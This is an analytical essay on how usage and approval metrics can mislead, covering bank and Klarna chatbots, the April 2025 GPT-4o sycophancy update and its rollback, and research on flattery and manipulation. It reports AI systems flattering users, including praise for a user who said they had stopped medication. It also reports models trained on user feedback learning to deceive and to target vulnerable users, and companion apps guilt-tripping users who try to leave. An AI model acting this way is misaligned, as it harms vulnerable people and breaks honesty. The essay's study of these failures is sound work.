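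The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disagreed. It said in *WIN*, its account of the dispute, that calls were going up and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August, after what *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes as a three-week review. The bank's statement said that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and the bank told the magazine Information Age that it had apologised to the staff. Its chairman later told shareholders, "We made a mistake" (Rose, *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*).

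There isn't enough evidence to conclude that people called back because the bot had failed to help them. The bank's public statement doesn't mention call volumes. The Finance Sector Union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months, but neither side has published a cause for the increase. The bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week from a total that was growing faster for some other reason. In that case the bank measured the bot's effect correctly but underestimated how many staff it still needed. To tell these explanations apart, the bank would have to show how many callers had already phoned about the same problem.

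The reduction of 2,000 calls a week was weak grounds for the decision in any case. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Microsoft, which has since built a new customer service platform with the bank. If the volume was similar in mid-2025, the reduction was less than 1% of a week's calls, and normal weekly variation could easily be larger. The reduction also doesn't explain the number of jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work 1,710 hours in total, so 2,000 calls would keep them busy only if each call took about 50 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it hasn't published them.

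According to bank figures reported in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026), about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions on the new platform in May 2026 were resolved entirely within the messaging channel. How good that result is depends on what "resolved" means. If the bank confirms that the customer's problem has gone away, 84.6% is a success rate. If it counts every chat that nobody escalated, the figure is a containment rate and includes people who gave up. The published accounts give neither the definition nor the share of these customers who made contact again within a few days.

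The Swedish payments company Klarna did publish a favourable figure for repeat contact. Repeat inquiries fell by 25% in the first month of its customer service assistant in 2024, according to *Klarna*, a promotional case study by OpenAI, which supplied the technology. The case study also reports that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and they finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

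The last of these numbers is the best evidence against failure demand. If the assistant had been sending people away with bad answers, repeat inquiries should have gone up. How strong this evidence is depends on details that Klarna hasn't made public, such as how many days it waited for a customer to return, and whether it would link a chat on Monday to a phone call on Thursday. The mix of questions matters too. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade publication CX Dive (2025) that many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive. Simple problems produce fewer repeat inquiries whoever answers them, so comparing the bot's chats with the staff's would unfairly favor the bot. Comparing all inquiries before and after the launch would avoid that problem. Klarna was still giving the same 25% figure in May 2025, more than a year later, which suggests that either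 the improvement had stayed remarkably stable or Klarna was repeating an old measurement.

That month Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). The change was small, although many people took his comments as an admission that the assistant had failed. Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson insisted that the company was "very much still AI-first".

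An outside test gives some idea of what the lower quality might have been. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. Ivanova quotes his description of it as a "filter to get to customer support". One person's test is weak evidence about 2.3 million conversations, but a chat that the assistant passes on after 30 seconds could still be counted as a short conversation. The two-thirds figure and the average of under 2 minutes would mean something very different if Klarna included such chats in them.

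By November 2025 Klarna was saying that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, and that customers were still as satisfied with it as with human agents. CX Dive contrasted this with complaints about generic answers and with a rise in customer service and operations costs from $42 million to $50 million in a year. The cost comparison is unfair to Klarna, because costs rose by 19% while active users rose by 32%, so the cost per active user fell by about 10%. The complaints are harder to weigh because they aren't quantified. An average satisfaction score could stay level if the assistant pleased many people who had easy questions and failed a few who had hard ones.

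Neither case shows that AI caused failure demand. Commonwealth Bank based a staffing decision on a call count that couldn't support it, and Klarna's chief executive was unhappy with quality while the company's published metrics all looked good.

### When more questions are good news

People also ask more questions when asking becomes worthwhile. Someone who used to look up two things a day because searching was tedious might look up five once the answers are quick and clear. All of that extra use is a benefit. A company that treated every rise in messages as a sign of trouble would discard improvements like this one.

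Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In May 2025 it announced that in its biggest markets, such as the United States and India, the summaries were increasing use of its search engine by more than 10% for the types of query that show them. Google took this as a sign that people were happier with their results. But the increase is about the same size as the one the bug caused at Bing, and a reader who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell which search engine had improved.

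There are reasons to lean towards Google's reading. The bug's effect was short-term, and frustrated people eventually leave, especially now that they can ask a chatbot instead, so a lasting increase is harder to blame on bad answers. But Google is the default search engine on most phones, so people may put up with a lot before they switch. Google's figure also covers only certain types of query. If the summaries encourage people to replace short searches with longer questions of the kind that triggers a summary, use will rise for those types and fall for others. Sessions per user, the measure that Bing settled on, would make this much easier to judge, but Google didn't include it in the announcement.

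Three further measures would separate the readings better than any total can.

| Measure | People find the tool useful | People fail and ask again | People fail and give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages | Up | Up | Flat or down |
| Share of messages that rephrase an earlier one | Flat or down | Up | Flat or down |
| Repeat contact about the same problem within days | Flat or down | Up | Flat, or up in another channel |
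| Verified task completion | Flat or up | Down | Down |

Rephrasing is the quickest to measure because the evidence is in the log. It is harder to distinguish a correction, such as "No, I meant the other account", from a follow-up question, such as "And what about my savings account?", which may come from a satisfied customer. A language model can sort messages into these two groups, and staff can check a sample of its decisions. The measure misses customers who leave after one bad answer.

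A company can identify some of those people by tracking repeat contact, if it connects its records. When a customer closes a chat and then phones, emails or visits a branch about the same problem within, say, seven days, the company has to count one person with one unsolved problem. It therefore has to check the reason for the second contact, since a customer who got good help with a refund on Monday may ask about a loan on Thursday.

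Verified completion is the most direct of the three and takes the most work. It means checking the result instead of the conversation, such as whether the refund reached the customer's account, the program passed its tests, or the person who asked for a new password then logged in. Many questions have no such result to check. For those, someone who knows the subject can grade a random sample of answers, or the company can ask a random sample of customers a few days later whether the problem is solved. The sample has to include people whose chats ended without complaint, because anyone who quietly gave up will be among them.

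A company should calculate all three separately for each kind of task. People may ask an assistant for more recipes because its recipes are good, and ask it each tax question three times because its tax answers are bad, but both will look like growth in the total.

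## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and the test results that favoured it

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The update seems to have raised usage by pleasing people, whereas Bing's search bug had raised it by frustrating them. The new version flattered users and endorsed almost anything they proposed. OpenAI later said that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they had liked it.

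OpenAI published a short statement on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer post-mortem on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI's account and the Times's agree on most of the story, but neither gives the size of any test result, so outsiders can't tell whether the test users were 1% or 10% more likely to come back.

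### How the training changed

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

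An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The signal based on thumbs scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, and the other changes add a bonus $b$ to the flattering answer, then flattery leads by

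$$0.4w - 0.3(1-w) + b.$$

With neither change, the flattering answer scores 0.3 below the frank one. Giving the thumbs signal 35% of the weight cuts the gap to 0.055, and adding only the 0.1 bonus cuts it to 0.2, so the frank answer would still score higher in a test of either change alone. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.045. Reinforcement learning can turn a small lead into a strong tendency, because it keeps making the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely.

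OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. It said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Times's sources said more bluntly that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) guesses that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. He quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings. Users who ask about their own business plan may hope to hear that it is brilliant, which makes them less impartial judges of the answer than a stranger would be.

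Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the April 2025 update to be the first time that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs data. But user approval was already part of the training. People involved told The Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to the Journal's report, which To Vima reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. The April update therefore probably strengthened an existing pressure to please users.

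### What the checks showed

Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. The version that staff came to call HH did best in the A/B test.

| Check | OpenAI's account | The New York Times's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally looked good, especially those of behaviour | HH was among the few candidates with the highest intelligence and safety scores |
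| A/B test | The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it | Users preferred its responses and were likelier to return daily, according to four employees |
| Expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep talking and over the top in its praise |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the deployment process | None ready, although work on one was under way |

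Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on Slack, a messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports, but nobody has confirmed that.

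OpenAI's offline evaluations did not test for sycophancy, so the good results were no evidence that the model was free of it. The company had known that sycophancy mattered. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

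OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and the "subjective flags" of its experts. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and has since said this was the wrong decision. Lambert has some sympathy for OpenAI, because he estimates that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers spend their careers learning to trust measurements over hunches.

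But the A/B result was weak evidence against the testers' worry, because users may well like a sycophantic model (later experiments on flattery suggest that they often do) and would also like one that was simply better. To take invented figures, suppose 10% of candidate models have a serious fault of this kind, and faulty and sound candidates each have an 80% chance of passing the A/B test. A candidate that passes still has a 10% chance of being faulty, however many users take part in the test. Now suppose testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 15% of the sound ones. Their objection raises the chance of a fault to about 31%.

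Choosing the most popular candidate adds a further bias. Lambert says that leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him they don't think about retention at all. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test optimises for retention anyway. Both can be right, because picking winners can favour retention and sycophancy without anyone intending it. If a team picks the candidate with the highest return rate out of five, the winner's rate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for such candidates. If return rates have a correlation of 0.5 with sycophancy, the winner will also on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than a typical candidate.

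### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. This left about a day for any checks between stages, though the product had 500 million weekly users. On Friday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. In its *Model Release Notes* that day, OpenAI called the model more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

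Over the weekend the company watched early usage and feedback while complaints spread on social media. People began deliberately prompting ChatGPT to give ridiculous answers. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

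On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). The company decided that day to withdraw HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies and found an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" in the old prompt and one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the new one.

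An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had suggested that the original prompt caused the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. The problem was in the trained model, so the company had to replace it. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says its monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday. It hasn't said whether the ratings and return rates had fallen by then, or whether they still looked good and public complaints convinced the company there was a problem.

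### Why the test group may have liked it

OpenAI has given part of the explanation, and the rest is conjecture. It said that its A/B tests lacked signals detailed enough to show sycophancy, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when shaping the update, without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Perhaps most users liked HH all along. If one user in 10,000 was annoyed enough to complain in public, 500 million weekly users would include 50,000 such people, enough to dominate social media for a weekend, while a test group of 100,000 would include only ten. In that case the A/B test measured the average user's preference correctly, and the mistake was to rely on the average alone. Lambert raises the related possibility that HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate.

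Flattery may also be more convincing in private. Someone in the test who was told their idea was brilliant had no reason to suspect that everyone else was getting the same compliment. After the launch, people could see ChatGPT praising thousands of strangers, including those who had asked about deliberately silly ideas. This would help explain why opinion turned so quickly.

Another possibility is that users may have grown tired of repeated praise. That would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback, but the company hasn't said how long its test ran. OpenAI could check by looking at the people who had HH the longest. If their ratings and return rates didn't fall before the rollback, this is a poor explanation.

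### The moving baseline

OpenAI returned users to the version released on 27 March, known internally as GG. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", which was true compared with HH.

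That comparison is the only one that an ordinary A/B test makes. Let $s_k$ be how sycophantic version $k$ is. The test for each release estimates the change from its predecessor, $s_k - s_{k-1}$, but what users experience after $K$ releases is

$$s_K = s_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - s_{k-1}).$$

Suppose a company rejects any update that raises a sycophancy score by more than 3 points. Five updates that each add 2 points will all pass, and the model will end up 10 points worse than it started. If the company then withdraws the fifth update, the model will still be 8 points worse. A test may not detect a change of 2 points, and the staff who try out each version are also getting used to the previous one.

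GPT-4o had plenty of time to drift toward sycophancy. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it was ChatGPT's default for longer than any other model except the original. OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI wrote that users "tend to prefer" the new version, but that it couldn't yet specify exactly how the responses differed. In January 2025 it described the model as a bit more enthusiastic with emojis. The March version became "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", and Willison noted that it had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. So there was evidence that people liked at least two of these updates. Drift is likely, but its size is unknown because nobody has published a sycophancy score for each version.

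Scoring every version on the same test prompts would reveal a gradual rise in sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-4o's successor, made a comparison of this kind. On prompts that could elicit sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the new model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. So more than three months after the rollback, the GPT-4o still in use scored nearly three times as high as its replacement. Running the same prompts on the May 2024 GPT-4o would show how much of that gap had built up over the model's first year.

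Developers could measure slow changes in how people behave by keeping a holdout group on an older version. The group would have to stay on that version through several releases, and its members would miss the improvements in the meantime.

### Earlier warnings

In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human ever had and was explaining the secrets of the universe to them. Altman passed them to several senior colleagues to look into. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

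GG arrived on 27 March, so unless all the emails came in the last five days of the month, some were about an even earlier version. OpenAI's release notes list the previous GPT-4o update on 29 January. If that version was already having this effect on people, returning to either GG or the January version could not have solved the problem.

OpenAI couldn't see how many users were affected. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. (It estimated the number of users in distress only later.)

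Some OpenAI staff had been worried for years. In 2020 the company's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the result was still a reason to be careful with a candidate whose main attraction was that people came back to it more often.

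Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote that when the April update arrived, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual. He called this purely anecdotal.

### Evidence since the rollback

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, but so many users objected that OpenAI quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day by then. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

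That percentage is a poor guide to how much people liked GPT-4o, because only customers who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that low use wasn't the only reason for the retirement. Officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain. The Journal's sources also said that staff had credited GPT-4o with helping to cause big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

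Individual users' stories describe both help and harm. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot, so it would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no worse than other models.

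Plaintiffs have made stronger claims about what OpenAI intended. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026), which concerns a suicide, alleges that the company designed GPT-4o specifically to encourage engagement and hold sycophantic conversations. Eight states that sued in October 2026 also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida's attorney general accuses the company of ignoring internal safety warnings (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). These are allegations, and Lambert thinks the April episode was a simple error in training and evaluation.

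The public record of the April update fits Lambert's view better than it fits a deliberate plan to flatter users. OpenAI had told its models in writing not to be sycophantic, and it withdrew HH within days. But the company admits that it released the update because users liked it, after some of its own experts had said something was wrong. By then, return rates had also become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. A company in that position can end up with a flattering product without anyone asking for one.

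According to OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in June 2025 after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes also record that in March 2026 it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as answers that end with "If you want…". The testers had made a similar complaint about HH, that it was too eager to keep the conversation going.

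The missing test results may still become public. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on how it keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. These records could show how much more likely HH's users were to return, how long the test lasted and what the expert testers wrote before the launch.

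## Why people approve of and return to harmful behaviour

The people who tried GPT-4o's flattering update before its release liked it, but one update at one company is weak evidence about users in general. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing the ratings people give to risky and ordinary conversations, and by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a critical chatbot. Results from both methods suggest that people often approve of answers that serve them badly. It is much less clear whether frequent use is itself bad for them.

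### Ratings of risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, searched for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could "disempower" a person. Such conversations could leave the person with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the figures are largely the company's own.

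A language model graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A severe case of distorted belief would be Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary puts the severe rate at 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

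The word "potential" matters because the grader had only the conversation, which usually didn't show what the person did next. Its grades were also fairly rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case could still be graded "severe".

Sharma and colleagues graded a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the user ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions all had thumbs-up rates above that baseline. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it can't be fully explained by people rating conversations about some topics, such as relationships, more generously than others, such as programming.

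People may have liked these conversations because Claude gave confident answers to questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?". When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude usually agreed with something they already suspected and seldom invented a falsehood. Someone who wonders whether a colleague is plotting against them may be relieved to read "CONFIRMED".

However, people choose whether to leave a rating, and this alone could produce a gap in thumbs-up rates. If happy users are more likely to rate a risky conversation because it moved them more, risky conversations will have a higher thumbs-up rate even if they make no more users happy. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The results are good evidence that a thumbs-up rate won't expose this problem, but weaker evidence that users prefer risky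 answers.

Both the thumbs-up rate and the share of risky conversations (those with moderate or severe potential) rose during the year. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose 8 points, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. More harmful behaviour by Claude can't explain most of that increase, because risky conversations stayed below 10% of the sample. Even if they had grown from nothing to 10%, and every one had received a thumbs-up, they would have raised the overall rate by only about 2.4 points. Better models probably explain more of the rise, since users had fewer basic failures to complain about. Still, anyone at Anthropic who watched only the thumbs-up rate would have seen nearly steady improvement.

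### Experiments on flattering advice

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when users choose whether to rate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done, and found that they did so 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

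Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to take the participant's side, about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

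| Outcome | Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

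Results like those in the last two rows would make a product team launch the flattering version. In the live chat, intention to return was 13% higher with the flattering chatbot than with the critical one. The team would miss the effects in the first two rows. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered.

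The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read. They were still considerable for a single conversation. However, participants reported only whether they would come back, and nobody followed up to see whether they did.

There are two other reasons for caution. The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They therefore compared a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves, and people might prefer a tactful, balanced answer to either. The researchers also didn't establish who was right in the real conflicts. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes situations. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, in which case the flattering chatbot gave them the better advice.

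### When approval becomes a training target

If a company trains a model on user ratings, the model can learn whatever behaviour earns high ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by using reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, because experimenting on real people would have been unethical. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

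A short calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Let $f$ be the share of vulnerable users. Suppose manipulation raises the average rating from a vulnerable user by $a$ and lowers the rating from anyone else by $b$. The average reward then changes by

$$fa - (1-f)b \quad \text{if the model manipulates everyone,}$$

$$fa \quad \text{if it manipulates only the vulnerable.}$$

With $f = 0.02$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, manipulating everyone lowers the average reward by 0.386, so training would quickly discourage it. Manipulating only vulnerable users raises the average reward by 0.006. This gain is tiny, but it is positive for any $f$ above zero, so training rewards a model that can tell vulnerable users from the rest. A dashboard would show the change as a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the thumbs-up rate.

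Simulated users are a serious limitation, because real people may be harder to identify or manipulate. Also, few companies train on raw user ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested something closer to normal practice. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best according to a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering answers much. This is partly reassuring, because the broader training target did not share the apparent bias of the thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

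Users can also draw out flattery by objecting during a conversation. In a separate analysis of people asking Claude for guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Pushback may not have caused the whole difference in sycophancy, because it may be more common on subjects where Claude already tends to flatter. Anthropic believes Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has only one side of the story.

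### Heavy users and their wellbeing

A month-long ChatGPT study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provides some of the best-known evidence about heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed results. The study recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

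People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and were more likely to use it compulsively. The regression coefficients on daily time were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5), 0.10 for dependence (1 to 5) and 0.04 for problematic use. All four are very unlikely to be due to chance. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) split the same participants into ten groups by total time. In the groups that used ChatGPT most, socialising fell significantly and dependence rose significantly.

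This doesn't show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both become lonelier and use ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them during the month. In addition, 61 per cent of the recruits didn't finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

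The study had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. "Heavy" use was also heavy only relative to an average of 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so we can infer little from the results about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

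The researchers did randomise whether people used text or an engaging voice. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people with text. Yet for a given amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent. A feature that raised usage therefore came with better outcomes, at least for people who used it in moderation, but the advantages faded among people who used it most. The comparison also holds time constant, so it leaves out any harm from the extra time that the engaging voice led people to spend.

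OpenAI also surveyed people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. But the differences were small, and the survey measured attitudes, not wellbeing. When Phang and colleagues ran automated checks on the conversations of about 6,000 power users, most users showed signs of emotional involvement rarely or never, and only the top tenth showed them regularly. Heavy use alone therefore doesn't identify the people at risk, since someone may use voice mode for hours for another reason, such as practising French.

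*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied people more likely to be attached to a chatbot. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The study used a statistical correction for the people who dropped out, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left. The study also didn't assign people to have a companion, so loneliness could be driving people to the app, the app could be keeping them from their friends, or both.

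### What makes people stay and come back

Companion apps have a stronger reason than most products to keep a conversation going, because the conversation is the product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six of these apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play a user chatting with a companion. After the companion had replied four times, they sent a natural goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app.

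Reviewers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user to answer questions or ignored the goodbye. The fun questions that xAI told Grok's companions to ask are a milder version of these tactics.

This audit is good evidence of how the apps behave, because it records their real output, but not of how people respond, because the "user" was a language model. A tactic that did work on people would raise usage metrics. For example, if users each send four messages and a goodbye, and a guilt-inducing reply gets one more message from half of them, messages per session rise by 10%. Session length rises too, although all of these users had already finished what they came to do.

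Return visits are harder to inflate this way, and Bing came to rely on them for judging its search engine. That makes sense for search, because a search engine has little influence on how often people need to look something up. Write a person's visits per month as

$$V = N \times p,$$

where $N$ is the number of occasions on which they need help and $p$ is the share of those occasions they bring to the product. If $N$ is fixed, visits can rise only through $p$, and $p$ rises when people find the product useful. A chatbot that gives personal advice can change $N$ as well.

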